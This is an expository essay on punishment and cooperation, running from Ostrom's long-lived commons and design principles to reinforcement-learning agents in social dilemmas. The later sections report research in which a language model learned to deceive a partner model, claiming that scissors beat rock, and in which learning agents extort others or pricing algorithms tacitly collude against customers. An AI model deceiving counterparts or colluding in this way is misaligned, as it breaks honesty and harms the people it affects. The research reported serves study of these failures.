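Experimenters give people a ready-made way to punish others at set prices. The philosopher Francesco Guala objected in 2012 that this shows what people are capable of, but that individuals in the small societies anthropologists study rarely punish one another at their own expense. Ostrom had made a milder version of the point in 1998, writing that people who share a resource seldom use penalties designed by an outsider and usually work out their own.

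Fehr and Gächter's examples from everyday life only partly answer this. The American drivers who fought queue-jumpers in 1979 took a personal risk, but that is an anecdote. Their other main example is the British miners' strike of 1984, when mining communities turned on supporters of a rival union that strikers regarded as a union of strike-breakers. People boycotted shops and cinemas, threw these men out of football teams, bands and choirs, and made them sing on their own in chapel. This is certainly punishment, but a choir member loses very little by refusing to sing with someone, particularly when the rest of the choir has also refused.

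The best-known field evidence against Guala comes from the Turkana, East African herders with no central government. Sarah Mathew and Robert Boyd reported in 2011 that the Turkana punish men who desert a raiding party or hang back in a fight, and that this helps sustain cooperation in warfare. But the community imposes these penalties together, so the example is stronger evidence against the claim that small societies do without punishment than against the claim that individuals seldom punish alone. Guala's objection therefore seems strongest against experiments in which strangers punish one another without talking, and weaker against those in which groups first discuss and agree on their own fines.

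Another way to spare individuals the expense of punishing is to pay them for it, but this can backfire. *Profitable third-party punishment destabilizes cooperation* pooled four experiments in which 3,099 people decided how to divide $20 with someone else while a third person could punish them. They were less likely to split the money equally when the punisher earned money by punishing. One reason may be that people no longer see a fine as a sign that they did something wrong when the punisher profits from it.

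## How long-lived commons keep cheating rare

For centuries, some communities have rewarded people who catch cheats, and their members have kept cooperating. Many of these communities share a pasture, a forest or an irrigation canal, the kinds of resource that Garrett Hardin expected users to ruin.

In *The Tragedy of the Commons*, Hardin (1968) argued that private property could save a shared pasture from overgrazing, but that laws or taxes would have to protect air and water, which nobody can easily fence. He wanted the people affected to agree to this coercion rather than have a dictator impose it, and gave the example of bank robbery, which society already forbids. But many policy analysts came to believe that a shared resource could survive only under private ownership or government control.

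Ostrom (1990) disputed this in *Governing the Commons*. She described communities that had kept a shared resource productive for centuries without dividing it up or handing it to the government. Hardin's pasture was open to anyone, but in the commons Ostrom studied, only members could take anything, and they had agreed on how much. Hardin later accepted the distinction. According to Zhou and Ianchenko (2026), in *Addressing Negative Commons Governance with Positive Commons Principles*, he narrowed his claim in 1998 to the "unmanaged commons".

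### Pastures, forests and canals

Törbel is a Swiss mountain village of about 600 people. Its farmers own their fields and hay meadows privately but share the high summer pastures and the forests. On 1 February 1483 the residents signed articles forming an association to regulate the shared land. Buying land in the village gave an outsider no right to use the pasture. A rule from 1517 allowed each citizen to send only as many cows up the mountain as he could feed through the winter, so nobody could buy extra cows in spring and fatten them on the shared grass. A local official fined anyone who exceeded the limit and kept half the money. The anthropologist Robert Netting, whose work Ostrom drew on, found the rule still in force in the 1970s.

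Cheating is easy to spot in Törbel because the herdsmen count the cows as soon as they arrive. They need the count anyway, since it determines each family's share of the summer's cheese. For timber, a forester marks the trees that are ready, teams of households cut them and pile the logs into roughly equal stacks, and the households then draw lots for the stacks. Nobody gains by making one stack bigger, because they don't know who will get it.

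In Japan, villages managed about 12 million hectares of forest and mountain meadow in common between 1600 and 1867. The political scientist Margaret McKean studied three of these villages. The headman decided when people could start harvesting each plant, and the mountain was closed the rest of the time. Anyone on the mountain out of season was breaking the rules, so a guard didn't have to work out whether somebody had taken too much. One village cut its winter fodder on a single day. Each household sent one adult, who waited for the temple bell and then cut grass in a line with the neighbours. When the grass had dried, they tied it into equal bundles and drew lots for them.

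Most of the villages hired guards, known as detectives, who patrolled on horseback in pairs. A detective could deal with an occasional offence by demanding cash and sake, which he kept. Offenders also lost what they had harvested, their tools and their horse, and had to pay the village a fine to get the tools and horse back. Penalties rose with the seriousness of the offence and the offender's record. In the worst cases the village shunned or banished the offender.

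Farmers near the Spanish city of Valencia use canals to share the water of the Turia river. Eighty-four of them met at a monastery on 29 May 1435 to approve written rules for two of the canals. When water is low, each canal serves its farms in a fixed order. A farmer takes as much as his crops need, provided he doesn't waste any, and then the next farmer opens his gate. Anyone who isn't ready misses his turn. The farmers elect an official called a syndic to run each canal, and he appoints guards. The syndics of seven canals meet every Thursday outside the cathedral to judge disputes in public, without lawyers.

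Castellón had a very similar system, and its books of fines survive for two years, with 441 fines in 1443 and 499 in 1486. Guards brought about two thirds of the cases and farmers brought the rest. In 42% of the cases someone had tried to get water he had no right to, and the others involved harm to neighbours or the public, such as flooding a road. Two thirds of the people fined in a year were fined only once. The fines were a few pennies at most.

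Ostrom used these records to estimate how often people stole water. About 1,000 households would each have had roughly 25 chances to steal in a year, or 25,000 chances in total. The books record about 200 thefts a year, or 0.8% of those chances. Even if the guards missed three thefts out of four, the rate would be only about 3%. The estimate is rough, since it treats every household as an irrigator and nobody knows how many thefts went unnoticed, but it would have to be wrong by a very large factor before theft looked common.

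### A fishery that could not limit its nets

The fishing village of Mawelle, in Sri Lanka, had good rules for sharing but still overused its fishery. Its fishermen worked from the beach with nets half a mile long. Only two nets would fit at a time, so the crews took turns in an order that gave every net a chance at the best place and the best hour. The crews kept to this order. Three murders took place during the two years the anthropologist Paul Alexander spent in the village, but he never saw a dispute about whose turn it was.

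The village's problem was the number of nets. Eight people usually owned each net, with one share each, so with 20 nets each of the 160 shares earned 1/160 of the year's catch. If a man left his one share to two sons, each would get 1/320. If one son kept that share and the other took a share in a new net, each would get 1/168. Once there were enough nets, a new one added nothing to the total catch, so the two brothers together received nearly twice as much as their father, while every other share lost about 5% of its value.

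A 1933 law limited Mawelle to its existing 32 nets, but officials didn't enforce it. A new road and an ice factory pushed up the price of fresh fish, and by 1945 there were 71 nets. In 1946 a government agent agreed to cap the number at 77. Politicians later helped their supporters register more, and the total eventually reached 108. When the owners of older nets tried to skip the newest 24 in the rotation, the two sides fought at sea, and police stayed for weeks to make sure the new nets got their turn. Ostrom estimates that the beach could use 20 to 30 nets well. In 1971 the average net went out only seven times.

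So mutual observation had kept people to their turns, but it could not keep out an extra net whose owners had friends in government.

### Eight principles

The rules in Ostrom's long-lived commons differed so much that no particular rule could explain their survival. She looked instead for features that the systems shared, and listed eight of them as design principles. Each makes cheating less rewarding in a different way:

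| Principle | What it requires | Effect on the gain from cheating |
|---|---|---|
| Clear boundaries | Everyone knows who may use the resource and where it ends | Outsiders cannot take what members leave, so restraint pays |
| Rules that fit local conditions | Limits suit the resource, and people who take more contribute more | A bigger share brings bigger duties |
| Collective choice | Most users can help to change the rules | Users can replace rules that are hard to obey or to check |
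| Monitoring | The monitors are users or answer to them | A cheat is more likely to get caught |
| Graduated sanctions | Penalties depend on the seriousness and context of the offence | Repeated cheating becomes steadily less profitable |
| Conflict resolution | Users can settle disputes quickly and cheaply | A cheat cannot hide for long behind an unclear rule |
| Right to organise | The government does not challenge the users' right to make rules | A cheat cannot get officials to overturn them |
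| Nested layers | Larger systems have organisations at several levels | One group cannot easily gain at another's expense |

The boundaries matter as much for honest members as for outsiders. A villager leaves a tree standing in the hope of benefiting from it later, and has little reason to do so if a stranger could cut it down next week. In terms of the repeated game, open access lowers the value of future payoffs.

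Members can overuse a resource too, so boundaries alone are not enough. In the Philippine irrigation systems Ostrom describes, the layout of the land can reduce the temptation to take too much water. Many of the irrigation associations divide their land into at least three sections and give every farmer a plot in each, so everyone has some land near the head of the canal and some near the tail. A farmer who takes too much water upstream may dry out his own crops downstream. The associations compensate their officials with plots at the end of the canal, which gives the officials a good reason to get water that far.

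The principle of collective choice helps separate cheating from disagreement. A detective in the village of Hirano once found thirty people cutting poles on the closed mountain, including the heads of some leading households. They needed the poles to support their vegetables and thought the headman had set the opening date too late to save the crop. The village fined them, but the fine was a donation to the school instead of the usual sake. A headman who learns that so many villagers think his date is wrong can choose a better one next year.

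Even a simple rule needs somebody to interpret it. If every household must send one person for a day's work on the canal, people can argue about whether a ten-year-old counts, or whether four hours make a day. Once some households get away with sending children, the others look foolish for sending their strongest workers. A cheap local court can settle these arguments before everyone contributes less.

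### Why people obey when fines are small

The most puzzling part of Ostrom's evidence is that the fines were seldom more than a small fraction of what a cheat could gain. In a dry season, one stolen turn at the water could save a farmer's whole crop, yet a thief in Castellón risked a fine of only a few pennies.

Suppose a stolen turn is worth 10, guards catch half of all thefts, and a thief keeps the water even when caught. The fine is 2 the first time a thief is caught, 10 the second time and 50 each time after that.

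| Times already caught | Fine for the next offence | Average gain from another theft |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 9 |
| 1 | 10 | 5 |
| 2 | 50 | −15 |

A farmer who cared only about these sums would steal at every opportunity until guards had caught him twice. A single fine of more than 20 for every offence would make even the first theft not worth the risk. The economist Winand Emons showed in 2003 that when a government can take only a limited amount from an offender and wants to minimise spending on policing, it can do best by punishing the first offence more harshly than the second. Graduated sanctions therefore look like a poor choice if their only purpose is to deter people.

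Ostrom explains the low fines with an idea from the political scientist Margaret Levi, who studied taxpayers. Levi described most people's obedience to tax laws as quasi-voluntary. They pay without anyone forcing them, but only because they believe that others are paying too and that the state can punish those who don't. The threat of force reassures honest taxpayers that they are not being fools. Ostrom thinks the same happens in a commons, in roughly these steps:

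1. Each user resolves to obey the rules, except in a dire emergency, as long as most of the others do the same.
2. To know whether the others are obeying, each user has to keep an eye on them.
3. The rules make this cheap. In Valencia, the next farmer in line is already waiting by his gate, so he notices if the farmer before him takes too long. That farmer, in turn, notices if the next one starts early.
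4. When someone breaks a rule for the first time, a small fine stops the offence and reminds the offender that people are watching. It also suggests to him that others who try the same thing will get caught.
5. If he does it again, the others have reason to doubt that he means to obey, and they raise the penalty.

In most theories of repeated games, players automatically learn what everyone did in the last round, but in a commons somebody has to go and look. A farmer who watches his neighbours learns whether it still makes sense for him to obey the rules, and he can't rely on others to watch for him. This gives him a reason to watch despite the apparent second-order problem that everyone benefits when one person catches a thief. His private benefit may not justify a whole night's patrol, but it can easily justify a glance along the canal while he waits for his turn.

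The communities added rewards for more demanding work. In Castellón the accuser received a third of the fine and the syndic the rest. In the experiments described earlier, though, people cooperated less when punishers profited from punishing. Rewarding the guards in Ostrom's cases may have done less harm to cooperation because they worked for the users, who watched them and could dismiss them. A guard who let his friends off risked losing his job, so these communities had something like Axelrod's metanorm without needing ordinary members to punish one another for leniency.

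A small first fine also makes sense if the offender is usually honest. The farmers in Castellón all knew what it was like to watch a crop dry out while water ran past. Someone who steals water once in that situation may obey the rules for the rest of his life, but a heavy fine could leave him too resentful to do so. The offender also suffers some humiliation, which matters more when his children will farm next to the same families.

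A community can tolerate more cheating when each violation does less harm. During the depression of the 1930s, nearly everyone in one Japanese village broke the rules, sneaking out at night to cut trees that were too large or using forbidden tools. Inspectors kept quiet because they thought the hardship would pass. The thieves tried to limit what they took, and the commons survived. During a drought in another Japanese village, one person breaking a dike could do enormous damage, and the guards were as tempted as anyone, so all the men patrolled together every night until the emergency ended.

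### A comparison with tit for tat and grim trigger

Castellón recorded about 200 thefts a year, or about eight in each two-week rotation. Under grim trigger, a single theft would have ended cooperation, so it would have collapsed within two weeks. Ostrom objects to Axelrod's work and other models of repeated play because she had never read about or seen a case in which people abandoned their agreement after one offence. Her objection fits grim trigger much better than tit for tat.

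Tit for tat comes closer, but it can punish only by defecting. If a farmer in Valencia responded to a water theft by stealing water himself, he would hurt whoever was next in line, whereas a fine hurts only the thief.

Tit for tat also treats a tenth defection the same as a first. Villagers remember further back, so they can be lenient with someone who has obeyed for twenty years and hard on someone who stole last month. Many players in the noisy laboratory games did something similar, overlooking one defection but not two in a row. A thief who pays his fine without complaint and then obeys the rules is behaving like contrite tit for tat.

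Retaliation still matters as a threat. People obey the rules only while most others do, so if cheating became common enough, they would stop obeying too and cooperation would collapse. Ostrom doesn't give a figure for the level of cheating that would cause this, and expects it to vary from place to place. Monitoring and fines usually keep cheating well below that level.

Members of these communities were also very likely to meet again, which is the basic condition for retaliation to work. The same families lived side by side for generations and expected their grandchildren to inherit the land. In a commons whose users change every season, a first offender might never return to face the higher fine for a second offence.

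### Testing the principles

Ostrom checked the principles against all the cases in her book. The long-lived systems followed every principle that applied to them, while none of the clear failures followed more than three. She had derived the principles from the long-lived systems, so those were certain to fit. The failures are a real test of the principles, but there were few of them.

Three groundwater basins near Los Angeles provide a better comparison. For decades, well owners there pumped as much as they could, since anyone who held back left more for the others. Only two of the eight principles applied at the time. Between the 1940s and the 1960s, the users negotiated water rights and set up new organisations, after which all eight principles applied and the race to pump stopped. The basins and many of the users stayed the same, which rules out some other explanations. San Bernardino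 County, further inland, had three of the principles. It had access to the same courts and also created a water agency, but its users could not agree on how to limit pumping.

Three of Ostrom's other cases fell in between, and she called them fragile. She based this label partly on the principles themselves. She would not call one irrigation project in Sri Lanka robust until its farmers had secure rights and a way to settle disputes, which are two of the eight principles. The fragile cases therefore provide little independent support for the principles.

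Cox, Arnold and Villamayor Tomás (2010) examined 91 existing studies in *A Review of Design Principles for Community-based Natural Resource Management*. An earlier version, *Design Principles are not Blue Prints, but are They Robust?* (2009), had counted 112. The published review found Ostrom's principles well supported. It also proposed a revised list, which, as the Resilience Alliance notes, splits three of the principles in two and keeps the others. Those three, on boundaries, local fit and monitoring, had each combined two requirements. The first principle asks for clear limits both to the resource and to the group of people who may use it. A fishing village can meet the second requirement without the first if it has a list of members but cannot control where the fish swim.

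The 91 studies are much broader evidence than Ostrom's own cases. But some of them tested the principles only implicitly, and the reviewers had to judge from someone else's description whether each principle was present. A researcher who has watched a commons collapse may also be more likely to describe its monitoring as weak.

Clark Gibson, John Williams and Ostrom reported in 2005 that, among 178 groups of forest users, forests were in better condition where people regularly checked that others were following the rules. This held whether or not the users depended heavily on the forest or had a formal organisation.

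In 2010 Devesh Rustagi, Stefanie Engel and Michael Kosfeld published a study of 49 groups that managed forests in Ethiopia. They used an experimental game to identify conditional cooperators, people who contribute more when others do. Groups with a larger share of conditional cooperators had healthier forests, and these members also spent more time on patrol. This supports Ostrom's account quite closely, since she argues that people who obey as long as others do also have a reason to monitor them. It doesn't prove that the patrols made the forests healthier, because living beside a well-run forest could also teach people that cooperation is worthwhile.

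Some principles matter more for certain resources than for others. In 2016 Jacopo Baggio and colleagues compared 69 fisheries, forests and irrigation systems. Clear limits on who could use the resource mattered most where it moved around, as fish do, whereas monitoring mattered more for forests and irrigation. In all three, it was important that rules fit local conditions and that what people took out was in proportion to what they put in.

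The strongest evidence on cause and effect comes from experiments in six countries, which Tara Slough and colleagues published in 2021. They proposed monitoring by local people to 400 randomly chosen communities, and most adopted it. Over about a year, people in the 400 communities used the shared resource less and were more satisfied with its management than people in 347 others, although the effects were modest. Because the communities were chosen at random, the difference cannot be explained by some being more trusting or better organised to begin with. The experiments also suggest that monitoring can help even when outsiders propose it, but a year is too short to tell whether the monitoring would last as it did in Valencia.

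Graduated sanctions have much weaker support than monitoring. These experiments varied whether anyone was watching but did not compare small first fines with heavy ones. The 1992 laboratory study discussed earlier compared groups with and without fines, but its fines did not rise for repeat offenders. In a mathematical model published in 2013, Yoh Iwasa and Joung-Hun Lee found that graduated punishment is efficient if people differ from one another, as in a village with a few habitual thieves and many people who occasionally break the rules. Emons's opposite result shows how much depends on what a model assumes. The low first fines in so many old communities suggest that graduated sanctions work, but these communities may simply have been unwilling to ruin their neighbours.

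### Objections

Ostrom chose her successful cases because they had lasted, so it is hard to tell why they succeeded. Many other commons may have had guards, clear boundaries and moderate fines, but disappeared after a war or a change of ruler without leaving records. If so, the survivors would make the principles look more reliable than they are. The failures in her book and the later studies reduce this problem, but most of those studies also cover commons that survived long enough to be studied.

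Survival is also a limited measure of success. In the Philippines, a different division of water among nine associations could have grown more food on the lower land without reducing harvests upstream. The members didn't complain about the division, which roughly matched the work each association put in. They supplied about 16,000 days of unpaid labour a year, much of it rebuilding a dam of bamboo, sand and rock that the river washed away at least once each rainy season. A more productive division might have been of little use if it had led people to stop repairing the dam.

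The cases were small, with at most about 15,000 users, and each lay within a single country. Ostrom's principle of nested layers offers a way to build larger systems out of small groups. In Valencia, for example, the irrigators on each canal run their own affairs, and the syndics deal with problems that affect all the canals. It is less clear that this would work for the atmosphere or the deep sea, because the top layer would consist of governments, which nobody can easily fine.

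Zhou and Ianchenko tested the principles on two much larger systems, the international trade in electronic waste and the group of volunteers and companies that maintains Linux, a free operating system with 6,773 contributors a year. In both, the aim is to keep out something harmful, such as toxic scrap or faulty code. They found that the principles tended to be present where management succeeded, but two hand-picked cases cannot establish much. In 2021, after researchers at the University of Minnesota deliberately submitted faulty code, the Linux maintainers banned everyone with an email address from that university. This heavy punishment fell mostly on people who had done nothing wrong, and it looks quite unlike what happened in Ostrom's villages.

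Local rules also depend on the authorities above them. Nepal nationalised its forests to protect them, but villagers who thought they had lost control began to overuse them. The government started returning forests to the villages in 1978, with encouraging results. In Alicante, another of the Spanish irrigation systems, the crown took over the farmers' dam in 1739 and kept it for a century. Mawelle's fishermen might have saved their fishery if officials had enforced the limit on nets, or had let the village enforce it. Hardin was therefore partly right about the need for government. The users of the Los Angeles basins worked out the terms of their agreement themselves, but they needed courts to make it binding.

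The principles put too little emphasis on equality among users. Ostrom counts Alicante as a system in which most users can help change the rules, but a farmer there needed 1.8 hectares to vote in the general assembly, and 63% of the farms were smaller than one hectare. In some Japanese villages, too, only a minority of households had political rights. Rules that suit the larger owners can last for centuries if the others have nowhere better to go. Ostrom notes that users in her long-lived cases did not differ greatly in wealth, skill or ethnicity, so these cases do not show how well the principles work where such differences exist.

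The hardest objection to answer is that the principles may describe successful commons without explaining their success. People who already trust one another will find it easier to set up a court and to leave their neighbours' water alone. Population growth may matter too. Japan's population hardly grew between 1721 and 1846, and late marriage and emigration long limited Törbel's population. In Mawelle, the population rose by 70% between 1901 and 1931, and the sons of the extra families wanted nets. Better rules might have saved the fishery, but they would have had to withstand much more population pressure than Törbel's rules did for most of the village's history. Ostrom called her list speculative and did not claim that a commons needs all eight principles to survive.

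## Retaliation in agents that learn from reward

Reinforcement learning programs learn their strategies from reward, whereas Axelrod's entrants wrote theirs by hand and the farmers of Valencia inherited their rules. A program starts with more or less random behaviour, collects rewards, and adjusts itself to favour the moves that earned more. It changes as it plays, unlike the tournament strategies that researchers evolved by selecting among fixed programs.

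Tuomas Sandholm and Robert Crites tested agents that learn from reward in the repeated prisoner's dilemma in 1996. They used Q-learning, in which a program keeps a running estimate of each move's long-run reward in each situation. All their learners found the best way to play against tit for tat. They had much more trouble against each other, where those with longer memories and more time to experiment did best.

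### Why two learners usually end up defecting

Suppose two learners begin by cooperating half the time, whatever happened in the previous round. Against an opponent that ignores history, defection dominates, as it does in a single round, so both learners defect more and more often.

A learner would get more reward by cooperating if the other player retaliated against defection, but neither learner has a reason to start retaliating. Each adjusts its strategy as if the other were a fixed part of the environment. Retaliation might teach the other learner to cooperate, but an ordinary learner doesn't take that later benefit into account.

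### Learning how the other player learns

Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*, added this benefit to the calculation. Let θ₁ and θ₂ stand for the numbers that define the strategies of learners 1 and 2, and V₁ and V₂ for the rewards they can expect. An ordinary learner changes its strategy in the direction that raises its own reward fastest:

change in θ₁ = δ × ∂V₁/∂θ₁

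Here δ is the size of the step. A learner using the new method, known as LOLA, assumes that learner 2 is about to take an ordinary step of size η, and tries to maximise its own reward after that step. To a first approximation, this gives

change in θ₁ = δ × ∂V₁/∂θ₁ + δη × (∂V₁/∂θ₂) × (∂²V₂/∂θ₁∂θ₂).

In the extra term, ∂V₁/∂θ₂ is what learner 1 gains from a change in learner 2's strategy. The last factor is the effect of learner 1's strategy on the direction in which learner 2 learns. (If a strategy has several numbers, these factors are vectors and a matrix.)

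A small example shows why this leads towards tit for tat. Suppose learner 2 cooperates half the time regardless of history. Learner 1 has one probability of cooperating after learner 2 cooperates and another after it defects, and both start at one half. In a very long game with Axelrod's payoffs and η = 0.1, learner 1's two probabilities change in proportion to these totals:

| Learner 1's probability of cooperating | Ordinary term | Extra term | Total |
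|---|---|---|---|
| After learner 2 cooperates | −0.75 | +1.05 | +0.30 |
| After learner 2 defects | −0.75 | −1.40 | −2.15 |

Ordinary learning lowers both probabilities equally. The extra term rewards learner 2 for cooperating and makes its defection less profitable, so learner 1 becomes more retaliatory. If η were below 1/14, the extra term would be too weak and both probabilities would fall.

In Foerster and colleagues' experiments, mutual cooperation gave each player −1 a round and mutual defection gave each −2. Two ordinary learners averaged −1.98, while two LOLA learners averaged −1.06 and played tit for tat with a probability of 81%. When a LOLA learner played an ordinary one, the LOLA learner scored −1.28 and the ordinary learner −1.54, both better than two ordinary learners did together.

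The researchers also tried the Coin Game, in which a red and a blue agent move around a grid collecting coins. An agent gains 1 point for any coin it takes, but if the coin is the other agent's colour, the other agent loses 2 points. Ordinary learners took coins of either colour, while about 80% of the coins LOLA learners took were their own colour.

### LOLA's weaknesses

LOLA normally needs to know the other learner's parameters. When agents in the Coin Game had to infer them from behaviour, the share of coins they collected that were their own colour fell to about 60%. LOLA also assumes that the other agent is an ordinary learner, which it can influence without having to adapt in return. This assumption is false when two LOLA learners meet.

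In *COLA*, Willi, Letcher and colleagues (2022) trained learners to make correct assumptions about each other. Their method worked with a wider range of step sizes than LOLA, and the learners earned close to the maximum total payoff in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, although they did not find tit for tat. LOLA can also move away from stable outcomes where learning ought to stop. Earlier researchers had suspected that its false assumption about the other learner caused this, but Willi and colleagues proved that learners with correct assumptions can do the same. An earlier method, Stable Opponent Shaping, guarantees convergence to such outcomes but keeps the false assumption.

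In *Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients*, Meulemans, Kobayashi and colleagues (2024) found that LOLA learners cooperated when they looked a few learning steps ahead. When they looked many steps ahead, they earned little because each tried to extort the other.

In their own method, an agent plays a long series of matches against opponents that update their strategies between matches, remembers the whole series, and tries to maximise its total reward. It can then discover by trial and error that its play in one match changes how its opponent plays the next, without access to the opponent's internal numbers.

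These agents learned to extort ordinary learners with strategies much like Press and Dyson's. Two fixed extortioners earn only the mutual-defection payoff against each other, but two that are still learning can earn more. Each makes cooperating more profitable for the other, so both learn to cooperate more.

This worked only when the group included ordinary learners. In a group of only learning-aware agents, none could watch an opponent learn between matches, and all ended up defecting.

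### Training against varied opponents

Google researchers have since dropped the division between ordinary and learning-aware agents. In *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) trained agents that could use the whole history of a 100-round match to choose each move. Each agent played half its matches against another learner and half against a randomly chosen fixed strategy that remembered only the previous round, without being told which kind of opponent it faced.

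The agents learned to cooperate with each other. Weis and colleagues explain this in three steps, which they also tested separately:

1. Because the fixed strategies vary so much, an agent learns to work out its opponent's strategy during the match and adapt to it.
2. A new learner can exploit this. When the researchers trained one against a frozen copy of an adaptable agent, it learned to extort it.
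3. Two extortioners trained against each other push one another towards cooperation.

When the researchers removed the fixed opponents, or told the agents whom they were playing, mutual defection returned. An agent that already knows its opponent doesn't need to learn from the opponent's moves, so it is harder to extort.

This is good evidence that variety can replace LOLA's special mechanism, at least in a two-player game. But every match lasted 100 rounds, and backward induction predicts defection in games of fixed length. Weis and colleagues chose that length because their small networks behaved as though the game had no end. More capable agents might learn to defect near the end.

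Two other results suggest that variety helps cooperation. In *Multi-Agent Learning of Reactive Strategies in Iterated Games* (2026), differences in how fast agents learned could determine whether a population settled on permanent defection or nearly full cooperation. *The Dynamics of Policy Gradient in Social Dilemmas with Partner Selection* (2026) showed that letting learners choose their partners can promote cooperation, but only if the population is varied enough.

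### Training language models to retaliate

Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, found that language models fall into the same trap as simpler learners, even though they begin training on these games with habits from human text and earlier training. The researchers hid the game's name and labelled the moves A and B so that models would be less likely to rely on what they had read about it. Models from several families cooperated to some extent at first, but ordinary reinforcement learning made all of them greedy.

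LOLA would be impractical here because its computing cost grows with the square of the number of values that training adjusts. Piche and colleagues instead adapted a method called Advantage Alignment. An advantage measures how much better a move turned out than expected. Ordinary training strengthens a move in proportion to the agent's own advantage, A₁. Advantage Alignment uses

A₁(t) + βw × A₂(t) × [wA₁(t−1) + w²A₁(t−2) + …],

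where A₂ is the other agent's advantage, β sets the weight of the extra term, and w discounts future and past rounds. If the agent has recently done better than expected, the bracket is positive and training strengthens moves that help the other agent. If it has done worse, the bracket is negative and training strengthens moves that hurt the other agent.

The researchers tested this on Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, a fairly small model, in the prisoner's dilemma and two bargaining games. In one of these, Trust-and-Split, two agents divide coins. A private rock-paper-scissors hand determines whether an agent values each coin at 10 or 1, and the agents exchange messages before making their proposals. Both do best over time by telling the truth and giving the coins to whoever values them more. These are the average rewards per round:

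| Pairing | First agent | Second agent |
|---|---|---|
| Two cooperative agents | 49.9 | 49.9 |
| Two greedy agents | 27.5 | 27.5 |
| Cooperative against greedy | 17.5 | 50.6 |
| Two Advantage Alignment agents | 41.6 | 41.6 |
| Advantage Alignment against greedy | 26.2 | 30.0 |

The cooperative agents learned from the sum of both agents' rewards, while the greedy agents learned only from their own. Advantage Alignment agents gave up some of the gains from full cooperation in return for much better protection against greedy agents.

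The protection also held against opponents that were still learning. A model trained against a fixed copy of GPT-OSS-120B, a much larger OpenAI model set to reason only briefly, learned to cheat it, sometimes by claiming that scissors beat rock. A model trained the same way against a fixed Advantage Alignment agent learned to cooperate, because cheating no longer increased its reward.

The method is not yet reliable. Two of the eight Qwen runs ended in greedy play, and all three runs with another model, Olmo 3, broke down and produced malformed text, though the researchers had not adjusted the settings for Olmo. Training also requires information about both agents' rewards, which competing companies might not want to share.

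### Learning to punish in groups

Joel Leibo and colleagues at Google DeepMind moved these problems into small simulated worlds in 2017. In their sequential social dilemmas, cooperating or defecting takes a series of actions. In a game called Gathering, two learners collect apples, and each can fire a beam that temporarily removes the other. They mostly left each other alone when apples were plentiful but learned to fire often when apples were scarce. The beam was mainly a way to get more apples, though it could also have served to punish greed.

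Meulemans and colleagues tested learning-aware agents in a two-player game in which apples grow faster if somebody cleans a polluted river. Each agent earns more reward by picking apples while the other cleans, and either can freeze the other for a while. The learning-aware agents shared the cleaning more evenly than agents trained by earlier methods and froze each other less often.

In larger groups, it is harder to punish only the agent who defected. *Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping* (2026) gives a version of Advantage Alignment for more than two agents that multiplies every other agent's advantage by the same measure of how well the learner has been doing. After a bad run, the resulting term therefore discourages the learner from helping anyone, including agents who did nothing wrong. This resembles a contributor who stops giving to a public good in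 protest at one free rider. However, an agent that can see who defected might still learn to respond selectively.

Reputation lets agents withhold help from particular individuals. In *Learning to cooperate with emergent reputation via multi-agent reinforcement learning* (2026), ten agents judged one another by their own experience and by gossip and did better than LOLA learners in a game about giving help. Cooperation declined when the researchers removed either source of information.

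Eugene Vinitsky and colleagues studied agents that learn norms from public sanctions. Each agent saw all the punishments in its group and used them to train a classifier that predicts whether the group would disapprove of a given action. The agents also received an internal reward for punishing in line with the group. Norms emerged, and under some conditions they helped the agents act together. But the internal reward makes punishment attractive from the start, which avoids the second-order free-rider problem. It also doesn't depend on whether the norm is useful.

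Useless rules can still help agents learn. In 2022 Raphael Köster and colleagues simulated a group of agents that foraged for berries, one kind of which was poisonous. The poison acted after a delay, so agents had trouble connecting the harm with what they had eaten. The researchers then made the poisonous berry taboo, so that eating one left a visible mark and other agents earned a reward for punishing anyone who had it. The agents learned to avoid the poison better with the taboo than without it.

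The group's total reward rose further when the researchers added a second taboo, on a harmless berry. The extra taboo gave the agents more violations to practise punishing, so they learned to enforce the rules sooner, and the prompt punishment then taught others to avoid the poison. Boyd and Richerson argue that punishment can stabilise almost any rule, but their argument doesn't include this benefit of useless ones. The benefit depends on the agents needing practice, though, and here too the designers rewarded them for punishing.

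### Pricing algorithms that may collude

Retaliation can also help a pair cooperate at other people's expense. Two competing shops face something like a prisoner's dilemma. Both profit if they keep prices high, but either could earn more by undercutting the other. If they learn to punish each other's price cuts, they can keep prices high, and their customers pay more.

Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, let Q-learning programs set prices for firms in a simulated market. Each program chose from fifteen prices after seeing both firms' last prices, and the programs couldn't communicate. In the standard version, each unit cost 1 to supply. Two firms that each maximised their immediate profit would charge about 1.47, while a monopolist would charge about 1.93.

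Under the market's demand formula, each firm earns about 0.34 a period when both charge the monopoly price and 0.22 when both charge the competitive price. A firm that undercuts the monopoly price once can earn at most about 0.41 in that period. If its rival then charged the competitive price forever, the cut would be unprofitable whenever w was above about 0.4. The programs discounted future profits at a rate equivalent to w = 0.95, so retaliation could easily have sustained high prices.

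The programs learned to charge high prices. To find out how they kept prices high, Calvano and colleagues forced one program to cut its price for a single period. The other program cut its price too, and both then gradually returned to the original level. The researchers interpreted this as punishment followed by forgiveness, and found similar results with unequal firms and with more than two firms.

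One objection is that Q-learning takes too long to matter in a real market. The researchers counted a run as finished only after the strategies had stayed the same for 100,000 periods. For a shop that changed its price once an hour, that alone would take more than eleven years. *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (2026) weakens this objection by showing that more advanced algorithms can learn to collude much more quickly in the same market, though they did so only in some runs.

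A firm could also train its program in a simulation first, but what the program learns may not carry over to a new rival. When Calvano and colleagues matched programs from separate runs, the programs achieved about 20% of the possible gain from collusion, down from 85%. That share partly recovered after tens of thousands more periods of learning.

A more basic objection is that the price war may not be a punishment. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026), in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, trained 1,024 pairs of programs in nearly the same way and then stopped them from learning. They found the same drop and recovery after a price cut. But in 960 pairs, one program also cut its price after the researchers forced its rival to raise its own. In 914 pairs, prices returned to the same pattern from any starting point.

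A strategy that retaliates against every departure from an agreed price could still deter cheating, so the response to price rises doesn't rule out the punishment explanation. The profits are stronger evidence against it, because although a one-period price cut lost money in 92% of pairs, the best possible plan for exploiting the other program raised profits by an average of 17.5%. The high prices seem to have lasted because the programs never found that plan, whereas no plan for exploiting tit for tat is profitable when w is high enough.

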